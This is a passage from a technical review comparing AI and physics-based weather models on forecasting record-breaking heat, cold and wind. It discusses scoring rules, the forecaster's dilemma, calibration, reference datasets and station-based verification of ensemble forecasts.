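This test leaves out every record that GraphCast missed and every false alarm that only HRES raised, which are the two kinds of error at the centre of the dispute. Counts for 2022 from Biegert and colleagues give an idea of how much is missing. For every 100 heat records on land, HRES forecast 152 and operational GraphCast forecast 60, of which 30 were correct. A set of cases where both models forecast a record could therefore contain at most 60 of HRES's 152 forecasts and 30 of the 100 records. For wind, it could contain at most 27 of HRES's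 99 forecasts and 9 of the 100 records. The shares in 2020 may have been different.

Selecting cases by forecast is a sound way to check whether one model's forecasts are too high or too low, as Lerch and colleagues point out. It works less well for comparing two models that both affect the selection. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, gives the example of a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only in hours when at least one of them forecasts 20 millimetres or more. Either system's developers can then bring a favourable hour into the comparison by raising their forecast to 20 millimetres. If the agency uses only the hours when the first system forecasts that much, that system's developers can avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9 millimetres.

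A rule that requires both forecasts to exceed the threshold has the same weakness, since either team can remove a case by forecasting a slightly less extreme value. Nobody did this in the record study, which used finished models, but the rule still doesn't penalize a model for the records it fails to forecast. The joint test supports the narrower conclusion that HRES was closer to the value in HRES-fc0 when both models forecast a record.

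### Forecasts of the mean and single runs

A more basic objection is that the AI models are trained to predict the middle of the range of possible outcomes, while HRES simulates a single possible outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a single-value forecast should be scored with a measure that suits the quantity being forecast. Squared error suits forecasts of the mean, and absolute error suits forecasts of the median. Both are common training goals for AI models.

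Wessel and colleagues argue that the record study confused the type of forecast with its quality. They compared HRES with the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022. HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble mean on more than 80 percent of heat records, and its forecasts were often in the top fifth of the ensemble's range of forecasts. It also had a much smaller RMSE on records than the ensemble mean. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink towards the mean, rather than to greater skill.

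In the earlier example of an afternoon that reaches either 30 or 40 degrees, a perfect single run had a larger error on the hot days than the mean did. A short calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows that this holds for any distribution. Let M be the mean of the possible outcomes given the information available, and V their variance. Let Y be the actual outcome and Y′ a random draw from the same distribution, which is what a perfect single run would be. Given the information, the draw is independent of what then happens, so its distance from M averages zero on record days as on any others. It follows that

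E[(Y′ − Y)² | Y > r] = E[(M − Y)² | Y > r] + E[V | Y > r].

In the example with a mean of 36 °C, forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of 4.0 K on record days, while forecasting a random draw gives 4.4 K. HRES is therefore at a disadvantage on records because it is a single run, and something else must outweigh that disadvantage.

The 80 percent figure supports the same conclusion. If HRES were a random draw from the distribution that the ensemble represents, it would be above the ensemble mean on about half of the record days, not 80 percent. Either HRES contained information about the coming heat that the ensemble mean lacked, or it was systematically warmer in the places where records occurred. The first is plausible because HRES starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, without the changes made to the ensemble members, and in 2022 it ran on a finer grid than the ensemble. The second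 is plausible because the records came from HRES-fc0, which shares HRES's terrain, so HRES and HRES-fc0 could both be warmer than the ensemble in some places even on ordinary days.

There are three main ways in which HRES could overcome the handicap:

- **Forecasting too much heat.** In the example, adding about 0.6 K to every random draw is enough to give it a smaller error than the mean on record days.
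- **Better information.** Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 K and an ideal mean forecast has an RMSE of 1.5 K. On days 12 K above normal, its RMSE is about 2.2 K. A perfect single run matches this if the uncertainty behind it is 1.3 K instead of 1.5 K, even though its RMSE over all weather is 1.8 K.
- **Reference data that resemble HRES**, as in the tests against HRES-fc0.

In the numbers for better information, a single run loses to a mean forecast on ordinary weather but beats it on records. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern, and it can arise even if HRES does not exaggerate.

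The calculation also assumes that the AI models forecast the mean perfectly. If their forecasts are below the true mean in unprecedented heat, as they would be if the models could not extrapolate, that would also give HRES an advantage. The objection by Wessel and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to treat mild AI forecasts as proof of a fault, but it does not explain why HRES had smaller errors.

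### Three scores for the same forecasts

In an October 2026 paper, Biegert and three colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the score. The colleagues include Zhongwei Zhang, who led the original record study, and Sebastian Lerch, who led the work on the forecaster's dilemma. The team compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using 708 start times in 2022 and lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days.

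They used three scores for extremes. The formulas below are for heat and wind, where f is the forecast, y is the observed value and r is the old record. For cold, the signs are reversed. A lower score is better.

The **outcome-weighted mean squared error** is the average squared error over the N cases in which a record occurred:

owMSE = (1/N) Σ (f − y)², summed over cases with y > r.

This score is the square of the RMSE in the original study, apart from small differences in how the two studies combine cases. In the example, 39.9 °C is the best forecast under this score.

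The **threshold-weighted mean squared error** uses all n cases, whether or not a record occurred. When Lerch and colleagues described the dilemma, they saw no obvious remedy for single-value forecasts, and Taggart later supplied this one. With a = f − r, b = y − r, and a₊ standing for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, it is

twMSE = (1/n) Σ [ b₊² − a₊² − 2(b − a)a₊ ].

The formula is easier to follow with numbers. In each row of this table, the old record is 41 °C and the forecast is wrong by 2 K:

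| Case | Forecast | Observed | Squared error | Threshold-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 42 °C | 44 °C | 4 | 4 |
| Miss | 40 °C | 42 °C | 4 | 1 |
| False alarm | 42 °C | 40 °C | 4 | 3 |
| No record forecast or observed | 38 °C | 40 °C | 4 | 0 |

The score penalizes the false alarm three times as much as the miss. This follows from Taggart's interpretation of the score as the average regret of many users who each act when the forecast passes their own threshold. Only thresholds above the old record count, and a user's regret grows with the distance between the threshold and the observed value. In both cases, the users with thresholds between 41 and 42 °C make the wrong decision. The observed temperature is at most 1 K from their thresholds in the miss (42 °C) and between 1 and 2 K away in the false alarm (40 °C), so their regret is three times as large on average in the false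 alarm.

This score does not reward exaggeration, but it favours forecasts of the mean. In the example with a record of 39 °C, always forecasting 39.9 °C gives an expected score of 6.3, while forecasting the mean of 36 °C gives 0.09. A random draw from the correct distribution predicts records exactly as often as they occur, yet its expected score is 0.53, almost six times that of the mean. Even a perfect single run would therefore score worse than the mean. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score arguably favours AI models trained on squared error.

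The **threshold-weighted potential CRPS** (twPCRPS) is meant to avoid favouring either type of forecast. CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for forecasts that give probabilities. Since the models give only single values, a statistical method first turns each value into a probability distribution. For each model, cell and lead time, the method looks at what happened after forecasts of different sizes, measured relative to the old record. It then finds the distributions that fit those outcomes best, under the rule that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. The score is

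twPCRPS = (1/n) Σ ∫₀^∞ [ G(z) − 1{y − r ≤ z} ]² dz.

G(z) is the probability, after this recalibration, that the value will be at most z above the old record. The term 1{y − r ≤ z} is 1 if that happened and 0 if not.

Suppose a cell had only one heat record during the year, 2 K above the old one. If the model's forecast for that moment was its highest relative to the old record, the recalibrated forecast gives the record a probability of 1, and the model gets a perfect score of zero. If the forecast was the second highest, the probability is 1/2 and the record adds 1.0 K to the sum. If it was the fifth highest, the probability is 1/5 and the record adds 1.6 K. Only the ranking of the forecasts matters, not their temperatures, so a model can get a perfect score without ever forecasting a record, which is why the score has "potential" in its name.

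The three scores produced different rankings of the same forecasts:

| Score | Result for records on land in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted | HRES generally best at all lead times, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted | Aurora generally best, HRES clearly worst at longer lead times |
| Recalibrated (twPCRPS) | HRES best at short lead times but with no consistent lead later, Pangu-Weather generally worst |

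On the recalibrated score, Aurora and GraphCast did better than HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Aurora did best on heat records at ten days. The differences on wind records became small. Pangu-Weather was last on observed records, but on the threshold-weighted score it often beat both HRES and GraphCast at longer lead times.

### Misses and false alarms in 2022

Biegert and colleagues also counted how often each model was right about whether a record would occur. The miss rate is the share of records that a model did not forecast, or one minus recall. The false-alarm ratio is the share of the records a model forecast that did not occur, or one minus precision. The frequency bias is the number of records forecast divided by the number that occurred. The values combine all five lead times.

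| Record type | Model | Miss rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
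| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly forecast 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecast 27 and raised 11. HRES thus caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms, or a little over three for each extra record. For someone who acts on the forecasts as issued, HRES is the better choice if missing a heat record is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the threshold is about twice as bad. A user could also prepare for a record when Aurora's forecast falls slightly short of one, for example by less than 1 K, which would increase both hits and false alarms.

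HRES clearly forecast too many heat records on land in 2022, so its small errors on observed heat records are partly due to the forecaster's dilemma. This explanation is weaker for cold and wind, because HRES forecast almost exactly as many of those records as occurred. A single run is still limited even when it forecasts the right number of records, so at least part of HRES's advantage over the AI models for cold and wind must come from better information, the reference data or the AI models' shortcomings.

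The false-alarm ratios point to shortcomings in two of the AI models. If uncertainty is roughly symmetric, a new record is more likely than not when an ideal forecast of the mean is above the old record, so fewer than half of its record forecasts should be false alarms. Aurora meets this standard for all three types of record, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather do not meet it for wind, where 68 and 76 percent of their record forecasts were wrong. Forecasting the middle of the range of possible outcomes can explain why these two models forecast few wind records, but not why most of those forecasts were wrong. Wind uncertainty is not perfectly symmetric, however, and differences between ERA5 and the ECMWF analyses may also have added false alarms.

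HRES does so poorly on the threshold-weighted score largely because of false alarms, which make up 86 percent of its score for heat, 65 percent for cold and 77 percent for wind. Misses usually make up the largest part of the AI models' scores, although false alarms dominate GraphCast's score for heat. The score counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a mirror-image miss, which partly explains these percentages. Biegert and colleagues warn that the score may not suit users for whom missing a dangerous event is worse than a false alarm.

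The heat result also applies only to land. When Zhang et al. included the oceans and Antarctica, HRES forecast only 36 heat records for every 100 that occurred. Aurora then had smaller errors than HRES even on observed heat records, at every lead time. HRES still had the smallest errors on observed cold and wind records.

### Calibration and information

A model can score badly because its forecasts carry little information about the weather, or because their values are systematically too high or too low. To separate the two, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted score into three parts:

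average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Recalibration here replaces each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, again under the rule that a higher forecast must not get a lower recalibrated value. Miscalibration is how much this lowers the model's score. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the average observed value. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated model improves on that score, so it measures the information in the forecasts.

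The models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. They differed mainly in miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for HRES and became much larger than for any AI model. Aurora was generally the best calibrated. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models' forecasts contain roughly the same information about record-breaking weather and that the scores differ because they penalise different kinds of miscalibration.

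However, "miscalibrated" has a narrow meaning here. A model is well calibrated in this sense if its forecast equals the average outcome that follows it whenever either one is above the old record. Even a perfect single run does not meet this standard, because it is one draw from the possible outcomes rather than their mean. In the example with a mean of 36 °C, a draw of 40 °C would still be followed by an average temperature of 36 °C. The gap between a draw and the mean widens as the weather becomes less predictable, so the miscalibration of even a perfect physical model would grow with lead time. The result for HRES shows that its values are poor estimates of the mean, which the model does not produce, but it does not show that the model's physics exaggerates extremes.

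The same split for observed records shows that that score depends little on ordinary forecast quality. Recalibration removes at least 85 percent of every model's squared error on record cases, and about 95 percent at ten days. But this recalibration uses the knowledge that a record occurred, which no forecaster has in advance. Most of the error on observed records is therefore the difference between a normal forecast and one made knowing that a record will occur.

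Recalibration doesn't make the comparison between a single run and a mean forecast entirely fair either, because it can correct a bias but cannot remove the random scatter of a single run. If the weather has a standard deviation of 4 K and an ideal mean forecast has an RMSE of 1.5 K, a perfect single run based on the same information would still have an RMSE of about 2.0 K after recalibration. A tie between HRES and an AI model on the recalibrated score means that their single values are equally useful. The information behind HRES could still be better, and only a comparison of ensembles can show whether it is.

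### The recalibrated score in 2020

The recalibrated score first appeared in June 2026, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. Its four authors, three of whom also wrote the October paper, applied the score to HRES and the standard versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using 702 start times in 2020 and ERA5 as the reference for every model. Besides temperature and wind, they looked at sea-level pressure and 24-hour precipitation. On monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

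This seems to contradict the precision-recall curves in the original study, in which HRES did better than GraphCast. Both methods adjust for forecasts that are too mild, but the recalibration is separate for each grid cell, while the curves use one gain for the whole map. A constant difference between a model and the reference data at a particular place therefore has little effect on the recalibrated score. The June paper also used a 1.5-degree grid, included the oceans and Antarctica, and took the old records from 1979–2019.

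When the test was repeated with ECMWF's analyses instead of ERA5 as the reference, operational GraphCast still generally did better than HRES, while operational Pangu-Weather did so mainly for wind records and record-low pressure. The use of ERA5 as the reference is therefore unlikely to explain GraphCast's lead, although the data used to fine-tune operational GraphCast included 2020, the year tested. In the later test on 2022, which avoided this overlap and used the finer grid, HRES did best at short lead times. GraphCast's advantage over HRES in the first few days is therefore less certain than the 2020 result suggests.

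The recalibration is also scored on the same data it uses. On the 1.5-degree grid, cells had on average only one heat record each in 2020, and about two thirds had none. The method can fit so few events very closely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* reports a test of how much of the potential a forecaster could have used in practice. The test used data from 2018 and 2019 to recalibrate HRES and Pangu-Weather forecasts from 2020. For values beyond the 99th percentile, the models mostly ranked as before, but both scored worse, particularly one day ahead.

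On records, HRES and Pangu-Weather received identical scores in this test because every recalibrated forecast gave a new record a probability of zero. The recalibrated distributions contain only values that occurred in the data used to fit them, and 2018 and 2019 were part of the period that defined the old records. Forecasters would need a method that can extrapolate beyond past observations to turn these forecasts into usable probabilities of a record.

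## Ensemble forecasts of record-breaking weather

The original study tested only models that give a single value. In its discussion, Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensemble models, which forecast a range of outcomes, to avoid the smoothing seen in models such as GraphCast. But they wrote that these newer models "likely face similar extrapolation challenges", because they learn from the same ERA5 data. In their May 2026 talk, they said that a test of ensemble models was under way, and a month later Zhang and Engelke told Dumé that they still suspected similar limits.

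Two other groups published such tests in October 2026. In both, AI ensembles generally scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat, but the size of the advantage, and sometimes which ensemble scored better, depended on the reference data. Results for wind were weaker.

### Scoring the chance of a record

An ensemble gives the chance of a record as the share of its members that go beyond the old one. The Brier score is the squared difference between this chance and the outcome:

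Brier score = (p − o)².

Here p is the forecast chance, and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The last column of this table gives the average score when the true chance of a record is 20 percent:

| Forecast chance | Score if a record occurs | Score if no record occurs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
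| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If the true chance of a record is q and the forecast chance is p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating the chance of a record therefore makes the average score worse, so the forecaster's dilemma does not arise.

A single run such as HRES can only give a record a chance of 0 or 100 percent. When the true chance is 20 percent, even a perfect single run, which would show a record 20 percent of the time, would have an average score of 0.32, twice that of a forecast giving the correct probability. Comparing one ensemble with another avoids this disadvantage and also avoids comparing a forecast of the mean with a single run.

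Larger ensembles estimate probabilities more precisely. To remove this advantage, both October studies subtract p(1 − p)/(M − 1) from each score, where M is the number of members. The result estimates the score the ensemble would have with unlimited members.

The Brier score ignores how far a value goes beyond the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes this by adding up the Brier scores for every temperature above the old record r:

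twCRPS = ∫ᵣ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

F(z) is the ensemble's forecast probability of a value of at most z, and y is the observed value. The recalibrated score for single-value models uses the same integral, but its probabilities come from a statistical method.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a forecast that follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 K. The old record is 40 °C, so the forecast chance of a new one is 84 percent. Working out the integral for three possible outcomes gives these scores:

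| Observed temperature | New record? | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | No | 0.60 K |
| 41 °C | Yes | 0.23 K |
| 43 °C | Yes | 1.45 K |

The forecast gets a penalty for a false alarm if the observed temperature is 38 °C, and a larger one if it is 43 °C, because it gave such a high temperature very little probability. Any observed value below the old record would get the same score as 38 °C.

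A simpler measure is the share of observed heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member. It includes only records that occurred, so an ensemble that exaggerates heat does well on it.

Even with a perfect ensemble, some record temperatures would be higher than every member's forecast. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 K, one value in 1,210 is a record, and the forecast uncertainty is 1 K. If all the distributions are normal, about 10 percent of records would be higher than every forecast in a perfect 50-member ensemble. With an uncertainty of 1.5 K, the share would be about 18 percent.

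### Record heat over land in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind on heat over land in 2022. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, has 56 members. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a possible state of the weather. Each member starts from different noise. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and was trained by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It produces different members by making random changes within its neural networks.

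The physics-based model used for comparison was ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. All forecasts started from ECMWF analyses at 00 UTC and covered lead times from 12 to 120 hours on the 0.25-degree grid. The main test used HRES-fc0 as the ground truth for every model.

Forecasting centres usually correct an ensemble statistically before they use it, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble. For each cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a bell curve with

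mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + seasonal term,

variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance).

For example, if the ensemble is usually 2 K too cold on a mountain ridge, the correction warms it by about 2 K. It can also widen the range of outcomes if the members are too similar. The researchers then drew 51 members from each corrected curve.

The AI ensembles had the best scores for records:

| Measure | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | ECMWF, corrected | ECMWF, raw |
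|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over raw ECMWF at 72 hours | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Records observed for every 100 expected from the forecasts, 72 hours | 97 | 94–96 | 72 | 148 |

The improvements in the threshold-weighted CRPS were similar. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by 22 to 24 percent across all the heat thresholds, including records, and its lead was slightly larger for records than at the 90th percentile. WeatherGen's lead in the Brier score grew from 16 percent at the 90th percentile to 21 percent for records.

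The corrected ensemble better represents what forecasters could do with physics-based forecasts. Judging by the Brier scores in the table, WeatherNext 2 improves on it by about 12 percent and WeatherGen by about 8 percent. A simple correction therefore removes roughly half of the AI models' lead over the raw ensemble. More complex corrections might reduce the lead further, and Wessel and colleagues note that forecasting centres use them.

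The confidence intervals in this study are more credible than those in the original study. Wessel and colleagues averaged the scores over the globe for each start date and resampled blocks of five consecutive days, so they did not treat neighbouring cells in a heatwave as independent. Their interval for WeatherNext 2's improvement on records is 23 to 26 percent. The AI ensembles beat the raw ensemble by a statistically significant margin in every combination of score, threshold and lead time, and the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 combinations. These tests still cover only one year, and a different year would bring different heatwaves.

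### Calibration and missed records

The raw ECMWF ensemble underestimated the probability of record heat. For every 100 records its forecasts implied, 148 occurred. Its members were also too similar to one another. At short lead times, their spread was only 65 to 70 percent of the typical error of the ensemble mean, whereas the two should be about equal. The spread was too small mainly on the warm side, which explains why so many records were hotter than every member's forecast.

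The corrected ensemble instead forecast too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 it implied, probably because a bell curve gives too much probability to very high temperatures. This partly explains its low share of records above every member. The AI ensembles had similarly low shares but forecast far fewer records that did not occur. Their shares are also close to those of the perfect ensemble in the bell-curve example.

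A forecast can give the right number of records but the wrong intensities. To check the intensities, Wessel and colleagues measured where each observed value fell within the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. If the forecasts are right, half of the observed values should lie above the median of that part, a tenth in its top tenth, and so on. For both AI ensembles, the actual shares differed from the expected ones by less than two percentage points.

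The AI ensemble means also had smaller errors on observed records, with an RMSE of 1.4 to 2.9 K, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 K for the raw ECMWF ensemble mean. Averaging smooths all of these forecasts, so smoothing alone cannot explain the difference. But the corrected ensemble's RMSE was about as low as that of the AI models, which suggests that much of the raw ensemble's error came from local differences that a statistical correction could remove.

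### Day, night and region

The results at 72 hours are for midnight UTC, when it is night over 64 percent of the world's land. Because Wessel and colleagues used a separate previous record for each hour, the new records include unusually warm nights, most of which the original study would not have counted. The AI ensembles' advantage was larger at noon UTC, when it is day over most land. Physics-based models have known difficulties with the still, cold air that often forms near the ground at night, and the AI models may have inherited some of these from their training data.

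For heat above the 99th percentile, the AI ensembles' lead shrank from about 30 percent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 percent at 120 hours. It also varied by region. For record heat at 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score by more than 30 percent in Asia, but by only 9 to 12 percent in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, where WeatherGen's lead was 1 to 2 percent. In a single year, a few heatwaves can determine a region's result.

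During the European heatwave of July 2022, temperatures in London, Paris and Brussels at noon UTC on 19 July exceeded their previous records. Four and a half days ahead, all the models had similar forecasts for London. As the day approached, the raw ECMWF ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low. Even 12 hours ahead, all 50 of its members were below the observed London temperature, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to values near it. For Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first but later corrected this, whereas both versions of the ECMWF ensemble were too cool at every lead time shown.

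### Results with ERA5 as the truth

The ranking became mixed when Wessel and colleagues replaced HRES-fc0 with ERA5. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen still had better Brier scores for record heat than the raw ECMWF ensemble in the 84-hour forecasts, which were for noon UTC, but the ECMWF ensemble was better in the 72-hour forecasts, which were for midnight UTC.

Most of the AI models' deficit came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0, which contains just over half of ERA5's heat records. The AI ensembles gave these events much higher probabilities than the ECMWF ensemble did. Those forecasts counted as correct when HRES-fc0 was used as the truth, but as false alarms when ERA5 was used.

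The standard version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse. Its extreme heat forecasts for 2020 clearly beat those of the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5, but were the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. An AI ensemble could beat the physics-based one against either dataset, but only if it had been trained on that dataset.

The statistical correction had a similar effect. When the researchers fitted it to ERA5 and used ERA5 as the truth, the corrected ECMWF ensemble beat both operational AI ensembles on the ordinary CRPS, which covers all temperatures. Part of the AI models' advantage in the main test therefore likely comes from having learned local features of HRES-fc0, especially in mountains, where they lost most of their lead with ERA5 as the truth. Learning these features is useful if HRES-fc0 is closer than ERA5 to the real temperature, but it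 does not necessarily make a model better at predicting how a heatwave will develop.

Wessel and colleagues tried to correct for the disagreement between the two datasets by treating it as random error. Their method uses the forecasts' scores against one dataset to estimate their scores against the other. With this correction, the AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset was taken as the truth. However, the method estimates error rates from all grid cells together, although the datasets differ consistently over mountains and along coasts. The corrected score is also unreliable for the rarest events if the datasets disagree too often. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with measurements.

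### Records at weather stations

Measurements from weather stations avoid the choice between ERA5 and HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations from HadISD, a quality-controlled archive. They compared each station's measurements with the forecast for the nearest land cell, if that cell was less than 30 kilometres away. For each month and hour, they required at least 400 valid observations from at least 20 years.

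Each station's old record came from its own measurements in 1979–2017, so the old and new values come from the same source, unlike the values used for the HRES-fc0 records.

| Measure for station records | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over raw ECMWF at 72 hours | 10% | 7% |
| Improvement in Brier score over raw ECMWF at 84 hours | 19% | 16% |

When forecasts were checked against station observations, the AI ensembles' lead at 72 hours was less than half as large as it was against HRES-fc0, but it did not disappear as it did against ERA5. This is the best evidence so far that these models forecast record heat better than the raw ECMWF ensemble. The station observations are not entirely independent of ERA5 and HRES-fc0, but neither AI model was trained directly on the station archive.

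All the models missed many more records at stations than on the grid. Between 50 and 52 percent of station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the raw ECMWF ensemble. A grid cell represents an area many kilometres wide, so its forecast can be too cool for a particular station. A local forecaster would need to correct any of these ensembles for the station before using it for warnings.

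The table shows improvements over the raw ensemble, so they may partly reflect local differences that a correction for each station would remove. Wessel and colleagues suggest correcting both AI and physics-based ensembles for each station before comparing them. This would show more clearly which forecasts contain better information about coming heat.

### Records broken by larger margins

*Beyond the record*, the October study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, covered cold and wind as well as heat. It compared four AI ensembles with the raw ECMWF ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two, five, seven and ten days. The forecasts were for midnight and noon UTC on a 1.5-degree grid.

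| Ensemble | Members | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 64 | ERA5 up to 2019 |
| U-Cast | 64 | ERA5 up to 2019 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | ERA5 and HRES-fc0, up to 2021 |
| GenCast-mini | 32 | ERA5 up to 2018 |

GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast that needs less computing power. Its results say little about the full model.

The old records in this study come from 1979–2021. A new record in 2022 therefore also exceeds the ERA5 values from the last years of WeatherNext 2's training period. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, a new record may not exceed those values, because the baseline ends in 2017.

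To compare places with different climates, Van Velthoven and colleagues divided each exceedance by the local variability:

depth = (observed value − old record) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values across the 43 years. If the old record is 41 °C and s is 1.5 K, a temperature of 44 °C has a depth of 2. For cold records, the signs are reversed. The researchers then moved the threshold from the old record to greater depths and recalculated the scores.

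With ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's threshold-weighted CRPS two days ahead by these amounts:

| Record type | Events beyond the old record | Improvement | Events beyond a depth of 2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18 to 34% | 28 | 55 to 62% |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34 to 41% | 203 | 20 to 42% |
| Wind | 2,971 | 16 to 19%, but GenCast-mini 29% worse | 200 | Positive, but GenCast-mini 37% worse |

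The gains shrank at longer lead times. Ten days ahead, with the old record as the threshold, they were 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 still beat the ECMWF ensemble at this threshold for all three types of record and at every lead time tested.

### Why the lead on extreme heat grew

The improvement of 55 to 62 percent for the most extreme heat is weaker evidence that AI ensembles can extrapolate than it looks, because it is based on very few events. Only 28 of about 4.8 million cases passed a depth of 2, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. In nearly all the cases scored, no such heat occurred.

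Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts, one for cases that passed the threshold and one for cases that did not. At a depth of 2, the AI ensembles gained mainly in the second part. On the 28 events, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini did worse than the ECMWF ensemble. Their better overall scores came from giving less probability to extreme heat that did not happen.

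The ECMWF ensemble had raised many such false alarms. Two days ahead, the total probability it gave to heat beyond a depth of 2 was 8.3 times what the observed frequency justified. Wessel and colleagues found that the same ensemble gave too little probability to record heat, but they looked at all records, on a finer grid, and used HRES-fc0 as the truth.

Differences between ECMWF's forecast model and ERA5 may explain much of the excess. If the model were always 1.5 K warmer than ERA5 in a tropical cell where s is only 0.5 K, a day that only equals the old record in ERA5 would have a depth of 3 in the forecast. The constant difference between the two datasets would then look like a forecast of unprecedented heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI models' growing advantage may come from such a mismatch.

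When HRES-fc0 replaced ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles' scores for heat still generally improved relative to ECMWF's as the depth increased, so the pattern did not depend entirely on ERA5. However, the old records and the values of s still came from ERA5, so this check does not remove the mismatch.

The evidence is better for extreme cold. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles improved on the ECMWF ensemble in the cases that passed a depth of 2. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS for these events was 0.38 K, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 K. There were also more cold events than heat events, although the same cold spell may again have been counted many times in neighbouring cells.

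### Where the physics-based ensemble still leads

The ECMWF ensemble did better in several parts of the test by Van Velthoven and colleagues:

- **Wind:** GenCast-mini was worse than the ECMWF ensemble at every lead time and depth. Ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also fell about 5 percent behind on wind beyond a depth of 2.
- **Heat with HRES-fc0 as the truth:** ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini generally had worse scores than ECMWF at the old record. All three had learned from ERA5 alone.
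- **Observed records:** Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 3 percent higher CRPS than ECMWF when only heat records that occurred counted. For observed wind records, the CRPS was 31 percent higher for ArchesWeatherGen and 27 percent higher for U-Cast.

A forecasting system that exaggerates can score well on observed records, so these scores do not show that the ECMWF ensemble is better overall. They measure how close the forecasts were when a record occurred. The wind scores are consistent with the earlier finding that HRES had smaller errors than the single-value AI models on observed records, regardless of the reference dataset.

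ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini may have benefited from starting from ERA5, which includes later observations than the ECMWF ensemble used. This benefit is probably largest at a lead time of two days, where the AI models' advantage at the old record was also largest.

### Ensembles made from older AI models

Another way to make an AI ensemble is to run a single-value model many times from slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) tried this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, SFNO, in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They made 50-member ensembles with four methods, from adding random noise to finding the small changes that grow fastest in the model.

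Their test is only partly comparable with the record studies. It covers August 2022 and defines extremes by thresholds from the 90th to the 99.5th percentile. Its score for these extremes measures only whether the forecast probability is higher when an extreme occurs than when it does not (discrimination). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

Globally, these ensembles generally did worse than both the ECMWF ensemble and AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble that ECMWF trained to forecast probabilities. The choice of AI model mattered much more than the method for changing the starting state. Over China, however, during a record-breaking heatwave, the best GraphCast ensemble scored 0.94 one day ahead for heat beyond the 99th percentile, close to AIFS ENS's 0.96. It did significantly better than the ECMWF ensemble up to six days ahead.

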